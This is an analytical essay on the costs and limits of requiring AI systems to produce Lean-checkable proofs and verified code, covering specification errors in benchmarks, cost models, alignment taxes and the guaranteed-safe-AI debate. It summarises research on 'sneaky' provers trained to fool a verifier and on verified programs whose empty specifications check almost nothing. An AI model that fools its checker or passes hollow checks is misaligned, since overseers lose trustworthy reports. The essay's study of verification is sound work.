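Sosso and colleagues ran three agentic systems on CLEVER and found errors in 80 of its 161 reference specifications. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all the findings. The most common error was misinterpreting the task's description, which occurred in 21 problems. The most common error in writing the Lean itself, which occurred in 15 problems, was writing "P and Q" where "if P, then Q" was meant. The earlier theorem about primes had the reverse mistake. Four of the 161 tasks were infeasible, two because they depended on open conjectures.

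The errors make the agents' scores hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 59 of the 161 tasks by CLEVER's own rules, but on 96% of the 157 feasible tasks, it wrote a reasonable specification and a program that provably met it. The agents judged which specifications were reasonable, and Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's judgments, so the 96% is less reliable than an ordinary Lean score.

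Some disagreements weren't errors. For 13 tasks, the description had more than one sensible reading, and the agents never matched the one CLEVER uses. The descriptions often left unclear how the program should handle unusual inputs.

A successful proof doesn't reliably expose a bad specification. Claude wrote programs for 34 of the CLEVER tasks with flawed specifications and proved that the programs met those specifications.

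Verification scores can be high when programs specify almost nothing to check. Vempaty and colleagues reran an existing system that generates Dafny programs on a standard set of Python problems, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny checked little beyond whether they were well formed and would finish. The example in the system's prompt had no postcondition either.

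A seven-agent system had to link each proof to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% did on another, probably because those specifications allowed wrong answers.

Tests can help find such mistakes. Xie and colleagues ran their specifications on deliberately wrong outputs to see whether any were accepted, and found 60 incomplete postconditions. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The original specification accepted −9 and −8.

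### A verified compression library

Benchmark programs are short, with a median of nine lines in VERINA and 33 in VeriContest. *P³* (2026) introduces a Lean benchmark based on real software libraries.

Zlib is a widely used data compression library written in C. In *Creator of Lean*, a Peterman Post interview, Leonardo de Moura describes how his colleague Kim Morrison had an AI system translate zlib into Lean. In a long prompt, she told the system to make the new version pass zlib's tests and to prove that decompressing any compressed data returns the original. The system finished in a week. Morrison then asked it to make the code faster without breaking the proofs.

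De Moura says he would have considered this impossible six months earlier. His description doesn't include the size of the code or the cost, so a developer can't tell from it how much more the verified version cost than a plain translation would have.

The theorem is strong, but it doesn't fully specify a compression library. A program that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy it. The tests cover some of what the theorem leaves out, including whether the output has the right format.

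Verifying software took far longer before AI. De Moura says it normally took ten times as long as writing the program. Amazon therefore verified only critical components.

### How software differs from mathematics

The Riemann Hypothesis has meant the same thing since 1859, and Mathlib has a formal statement of it, although no one has proved it. Software rarely starts with a specification that precise. De Moura says developers often begin without knowing exactly what their program should do, although they usually have some properties in mind.

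A slow program can sometimes serve as the specification. A developer can write a simple version that is obviously correct, then ask an AI system for a fast version and a proof that the two always give the same result. This works for sorting, but not for tasks where nobody can write even the slow version.

Published standards also help. Cryptographic algorithms usually have exact public definitions, so a team verifying them doesn't have to invent the specification. Lean FRO, the non-profit behind Lean, lists Microsoft's verification of algorithms in its cryptographic library SymCrypt among recent projects.

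*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* suggests checking that a set of security policies is consistent, or that a smart contract (a program that carries out an agreement automatically) limits someone's liability. It argues that such problems are easier than formalizing research mathematics. That's probably true of the proofs, but as one reader replied, the laborious part for people is deciding whether the specification captures what was intended.

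Requirements also change. De Moura's example is Lean's own simplifier, which has no complete specification because users keep asking for new behaviour. When a program changes, its proofs may break even if the new code is correct. AI has made broken proofs much less of a problem. De Moura recently had an AI system rewrite proofs that he hadn't written and didn't understand, and Lean could check the result.

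Verifying programs that control machines also requires assumptions about the physical world. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, was destroyed after a number in its guidance software grew too large for its allotted space. The software came from Ariane 4, whose lower horizontal speed had kept the number small. Formal verification would have required a proof that the number always fit. Engineers could have proved this by assuming Ariane 4's flight path, but the proof, though valid, would not have applied to Ariane 5. Only measurements and engineering judgment can show whether such an assumption is true.

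### Outputs with no known specification

Nobody knows how to write a complete formal specification for many of the things people ask AI systems to produce, such as an accurate summary, a good translation, sound legal advice, a correct diagnosis from a patient's description or a program that people find easy to use. Success in these tasks depends on what words mean to people, what a particular person needs or what is wrong with a patient, so adding a library to Mathlib wouldn't solve the problem.

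A developer can still verify some properties of such outputs. For an image classifier, a proof might show that small changes to a particular photograph never change the label, but it would not show that the label is right. For a summary, a program can check that every quotation appears in the original document, but the summary can still leave out the main point.

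## What a requirement for checkable output would cost a developer

Requiring formally checkable output would save a developer money on some mathematics but waste it on the rest. The cost depends mainly on what the developer must deliver in Lean and who would otherwise have to check the output. A developer couldn't meet the requirement for an output that has no complete specification, such as a diagnosis.

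### Three kinds of tax

AI safety researchers call the extra burden of making a system behave as people intend an "alignment tax". *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) divides it into performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes, and the same division works for a capability tax.

The performance tax is a loss in what the system can do, which a developer would incur on every problem that its system solves in prose but can't convert to Lean. The development tax covers staff, training and other expenses, such as writing definitions that Mathlib lacks. The time-to-deployment tax is delay, such as the 17 hours OpenAI spent putting its Navier–Stokes proof into Lean. Kokotajlo (2020) had already drawn a similar distinction between competing on performance, cost and date in *Three kinds of competitiveness*.

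Leike suggests measuring a performance tax by how much extra computing a model needs at the time of use to regain its old score. If it always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. He puts the tax at 40% for a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but his definition gives 30%, because only three of the four answers are extra.

The tax can be negative, meaning that the model becomes more capable. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to base models of similar size. In one comparison, people on average preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

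### Three possible requirements

A rule about checkable mathematics could mean at least three things:

| Requirement | What the developer loses | Most useful measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Reason only in Lean | Arguments that the model would have found in prose | Lean score without any prose planning |
| Deliver a Lean proof with every result | Results that the system can't convert | Conversion rate |
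| Deliver a Lean proof for high-stakes results only | High-stakes results that the system can't convert | Conversion rate and cost for those results |

The first is by far the harshest. Numina-Lean-Agent, for example, would lose its informal prover, and it solved far fewer Putnam problems without it. The usual formal-informal gap understates this loss, because most current Lean scores come from systems that plan their proofs in natural language.

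Under the second requirement, the system could plan in any way. OpenAI's October release gives some idea of how much the rule would hold back. The Indian Express reports that the collection contained 719 results after three withdrawals, and that OpenAI said it had formalized 300 of them. If every result had needed a Lean proof, the other 419 (58%) would have had to wait. OpenAI may not have finished formalizing them, so the permanent loss would probably be smaller.

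The cost of the third requirement depends on how many results count as high-stakes. If 5% of results need a Lean proof, and each proof costs ten times as much as the prose answer, the average cost per result rises by 50%. Someone also has to decide which results qualify, and a result's stakes can change. A lemma that interests nobody today could become the basis of an encryption system in ten years. It might make more sense to require the Lean proof when someone wants to rely on the result than when the developer publishes it.

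### What legible reasoning costs

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how much performance is lost when prose solutions must be checkable. They trained models from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, the models' accuracy rose, but their solutions got longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

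Kirchner and colleagues then trained a model to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. They rewarded the larger model for solutions the verifier accepted, which had to be correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. They then trained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the cycle.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility* found that, by the end of training, people could judge the model's helpful solutions about as well as its solutions from before training. But this method improved accuracy only about half as much as rewarding correct answers alone.

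Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax, and they suspect that their experiment overstates it. The model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. It might have lost less accuracy if it had reasoned freely and a second model had written the explanation. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes this arrangement, with one model trained to solve problems and another to translate its solutions into a checkable form. A system that finds a proof in prose and then translates it into Lean works similarly. This is another reason to expect the first requirement to burden a developer far more than the second.

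The experiment doesn't measure the effect of requiring Lean proofs, though. Its verifier was a fallible model, and the results depended on that model's size. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the larger model's computing made training unstable, while a verifier of equal size led to accurate solutions that people found hard to read. Lean's kernel needs no such training, but it also doesn't push a model to write readably, as Alpöge's 17 million lines show. A rule requiring proofs that Lean could check and people could follow would add a legibility tax to the cost of formalizing.

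Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that under very strict definitions, a system that never makes a false claim, and that people assume never does, can't always match human reasoning. These definitions are much stricter than anything a regulator is likely to require, so the theorem is little help in estimating how much performance a developer would lose in practice.

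### Cost per correct result

To compare the formats fairly, a developer has to include the cost of checking. Suppose a prose proof costs c to generate and h to review, and a share p of the proofs are correct. It takes 1/p attempts on average to get a correct one, so each correct result costs (c + h)/p.

Reviewers also accept some wrong proofs. If a share p of proofs is correct, there are (1 − p)/p wrong proofs for each correct one. If reviewers accept a share fp of the wrong proofs, and each accepted error causes a loss of L, the expected loss per correct proof is fp × L × (1 − p)/p.

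In Lean, an attempt costs c′ and succeeds with probability p′. Lean rejects failed attempts, so nobody has to read them. Someone does have to audit the statement of each successful proof, at a cost of s. Lean is therefore cheaper when:

c′/p′ + s < (c + h)/p + fp × L × (1 − p)/p

This assumes that reviewers never reject a correct prose proof and that the audit catches every mistranslated statement. Neither is quite true.

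The next table applies the formula to two cases. All the inputs are assumptions. In the first case, a tutoring company wants proofs of textbook exercises, and a model grader can review them cheaply. In the second, a company wants a research theorem proved, and an expert needs about 50 hours at $100 an hour to review each proof.

| | Textbook exercise | Research theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Generating a prose proof (c) | $0.10 | $200 |
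| Reviewing it (h) | $0.40 | $5,000 |
| Share of prose proofs that are correct (p) | 90% | 25% |
| Share of wrong proofs accepted (fp) | 10% | 10% |
| Loss from an accepted error (L) | $5 | $20,000 |
| Generating a Lean attempt (c′) | $1 | $2,000 |
| Success rate in Lean (p′) | 80% | 20% |
| Auditing the statement (s) | $0.50 | $1,000 |
| **Cost per correct result in prose** | **$0.61** | **$26,800** |
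| **Cost per correct result in Lean** | **$1.75** | **$11,000** |

Prose is much cheaper than Lean for the exercise. For the research theorem, Lean costs less than half as much as prose, even though each attempt costs ten times more to generate and is less likely to succeed. Most of the cost of prose comes from experts reading four proofs to find one that works.

Lean would look more expensive under Leike's way of measuring the tax, because generating enough attempts to get one correct research result costs $800 in prose and $10,000 in Lean, a tax of 1,150%. A developer that looks only at its computing bill could reject Lean even when it would save money overall.

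Better model graders weaken the economic case for Lean. In the research example, suppose a model grader screens the prose proofs first, at negligible cost, and rejects 80% of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. Experts then read 1.6 proofs per correct result instead of four, and the total cost of prose falls to $10,000, slightly less than Lean. This is optimistic, because the wrong proofs that get past the grader may also be the ones that fool experts.

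Weak library coverage can also make Lean the more expensive option. With the original review costs, Lean is cheaper for the research theorem unless its success rate drops below about 8%. In a field that Mathlib barely covers, the success rate could easily be that low, and auditing new definitions could cost far more than $1,000.

The loss from an error is the hardest input to estimate, because it depends on who builds on the result. OpenAI withdrew three of its October papers because of a sign error in one of them; the other two relied on a construction from that paper. If hundreds of papers had used that construction, the loss from finding the mistake late would have been much greater.

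### Who pays for review

These totals include every cost, but a developer may not pay all of the costs itself. If it publishes prose proofs and leaves the checking to mathematicians, it pays $800 per correct result in the research example. Producing the proofs in Lean would cost it $10,000 per correct result, or $11,000 if it also paid for the audit. The requirement can therefore save money for mathematics as a whole while greatly increasing the developer's costs.

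Some mathematicians and computer scientists already object to bearing this expense. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, told The Indian Express that companies shouldn't release a flood of unverified proofs and expect researchers to check them unpaid. Wrong proofs do some harm to a company's reputation, but that loss is probably much smaller than the cost of 50 hours of expert time for every proof.

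### Is the requirement a tax or a boost?

The most obvious burden is converting informal proofs into formal ones, but the time this takes is falling quickly. The blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalize OpenAI's 166-page proof. This estimate uses a 2005 figure of 40 hours per textbook page and assumes that a page of research is 20 times harder. OpenAI formalized the proof in 17 hours, so the post concludes that the time required has fallen by four orders of magnitude.

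That comparison is misleading, because the 17 hours are clock time and OpenAI could run many agents at once. One reader put the computing cost of the Lean stage at $1 million to $2 million, without giving a source. At $100 an hour, the human work would have cost about $13 million, so the saving would be roughly tenfold. The saving in time was much larger. The Next Web reports that Buzzard expects people will soon formalize modern research as they produce it.

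Missing libraries are harder to fix. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper calling for AI systems to come with mathematical safety guarantees, offers the best reply. It argues that once people have written good specifications and developed scalable ways to check systems against them, each new system should cost much less to verify. In Mathlib, one definition can similarly serve thousands of later theorems. But AI-written proofs often add little that other projects can reuse, so a rule would have to reward contributions to shared libraries as well as finished proofs.

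Delay matters less than it did when formalizing a major result took weeks, though a developer can still lose credit for a discovery by waiting. Outputs with no complete specification are a harder problem, because verifying part of an output leaves the rest unchecked.

The main argument that requiring checkable output helps a developer is that Lean led people to trust the Riemann Hypothesis proof. Reusable lemmas and training rewards are further benefits. *The case for a negative alignment tax* similarly argues that making an AI system safer could also make it more capable.

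But a developer can get all these benefits without a rule. Alpöge chose Lean without being required to, because it suited his result. A rule changes what a developer does only where the developer would have preferred prose, and these are mostly cases where Lean's drawbacks for the developer outweigh its benefits. The benefit in training is doubtful anyway, because tests haven't shown that rewards based on Lean improve a model's prose mathematics.

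A requirement could still leave developers better off if it got them to build something that none of them would pay for alone. A shared library is the best candidate, since each company would rather wait for another to write the missing definitions. A requirement could also help a company whose managers underestimate Lean, but that is a weak reason to impose it on every developer.

### What advocates and critics claim

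The best-known proposals for formal guarantees go well beyond mathematics. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want advanced AI to run only as software that carries a proof of its safety. They also suggest that people could demand safety proofs for the actions an opaque AI recommends, since a proof is easy to check even if nobody understands the system that wrote it.

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect a requirement for checkable output to reduce performance. They think neural networks are powerful because they learn well, and that once a network has learned a good algorithm, ordinary code could run it just as efficiently. Humans or other AI systems would extract the algorithm and verify it. Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that safety would be worth a large expense.

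They wrote in 2023 that automated theorem proving seemed to be on the verge of a revolution, and they were right. But today's best provers are neural networks, so their success shows that AI can write proofs. It doesn't show that anyone can turn a large network into verified code without losing performance.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a broader range of guarantees, including limits on the probability of harm. Each guarantee needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier. They think systems with these guarantees could remain competitive with systems that lack them. They would put the burden of proof on developers once a system passes some level of risk or capability, so their proposal is closest to the third requirement.

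In one example, the specification for a medical diagnosis system is that it should diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatments, and the world model is a model of the human body. This specification describes what people want, but it would need much more work before a verifier could check it.

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs can't give strong guarantees about the physical world. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but the proof covered only bugs in the code. Dickson cites an analysis attributing about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so such a proof doesn't address the other 80%.

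Dickson also considers Tegmark and Omohundro's example of a DNA synthesis machine that can't make anything harmful. Proving that an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmless could require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes. Dickson accepts that AI will help write proofs, but he expects it to help much less with the models and data the proofs depend on.

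A commenter replied that Dickson was attacking a much more ambitious proposal than necessary. A machine could come with a proof that it will refuse to make certain known pathogens, and that proof wouldn't require a simulated body. This seems right, and the proof would be similar to verifying ordinary software. But it would cover only the pathogens on the list, so it would be much weaker than a guarantee against harm.

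In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but objects to doing this instead of building generally capable AI, partly because he thinks it would be uncompetitive. The reply *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by one of the position paper's co-authors, defends the approach against him and Dickson.

In the discussion under that reply, a critic asked what share of economically valuable work would remain if people limited AI to tasks they could formally verify. That share is the most important number for a developer facing a general rule, because if it were 10%, the developer would lose 90% of its potential business however good its Lean prover was. Another commenter found most of the agenda unrealistic for the near future but thought AI could do a lot to improve software security, where useful specifications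 already exist.

By autumn 2026, few people doubted that AI could write long formal proofs, and the debate had shifted towards specifications. Sundararajan agrees that Lean can tell valid steps from invalid ones, but she doesn't think a Lean proof settles whether a result is correct. A reader of the Navier–Stokes blog post pointed out that cheaper proofs make it easier to test and revise a specification. This should help, but someone still has to notice when it is wrong.

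### Rivals who don't comply

A developer that could otherwise accept a performance tax may be unable to if its competitors avoid it. Leike warns that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. He mentions that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely used. But he notes that the products differed in other ways, so the safeguards may not be the reason.

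In mathematics, a buyer's choice depends largely on whether it needs to know that the result is correct. In the research example, a rival could produce a correct prose result for $800, but the buyer would then face $26,000 in review costs and expected losses from errors. A buyer that bears those costs should prefer the Lean proof, even at a much higher price. The rival will win the sale if the buyer mainly wants a plausible answer quickly or can pass the cost of errors on to someone else.

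A developer bound by the rule could also lose credit for a result, because a competitor that publishes in prose can announce it while the developer is still formalizing the proof. One solution is to let developers publish a prose claim immediately but require the Lean proof before anyone treats the result as established. Journals, prize committees and customers could set this condition themselves, and it would apply equally to developers in countries without the rule.

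Leike thinks AI systems doing alignment research could tolerate a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax, because they are meant to make progress that everyone shares. Some pure mathematics is similar, since a university group formalizing a textbook doesn't lose customers when another group works faster in prose. Companies racing to solve famous problems can tolerate less delay.

The EA Forum's entry on the alignment tax describes Paul Christiano's distinction between reducing the tax and getting developers to accept it, through persuasion or coordination. Better provers and larger libraries reduce it. Getting every developer to accept the rest is harder. Tegmark and Omohundro propose enforcing compliance through hardware, so that powerful chips would run a program only if it came with a proof that it met agreed standards. This would stop rivals from ignoring the rule only if nearly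 all chip makers took part and nobody could bypass the protections, and it would be far too heavy-handed for a rule about mathematics.

Dalrymple and colleagues hope that formal guarantees will make agreements between rivals easier, because each side can check a proof without trusting the other. They compare this with nuclear treaties that depend on verification. The comparison works well for a published theorem, since anyone can run the Lean code. But Dickson points out that if the proof is about a deployed AI system, the other side would also have to confirm that the running system is the one the proof describes, which could require continuous inspections.

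A developer's rival could publish its best results in Lean and privately use thousands of unchecked ones to design products or train its next model. Even perfect published proofs wouldn't show what the rival had left out. A rule enforced by journals or customers wouldn't cover the private results, and finding them would require access to the rival's internal work.
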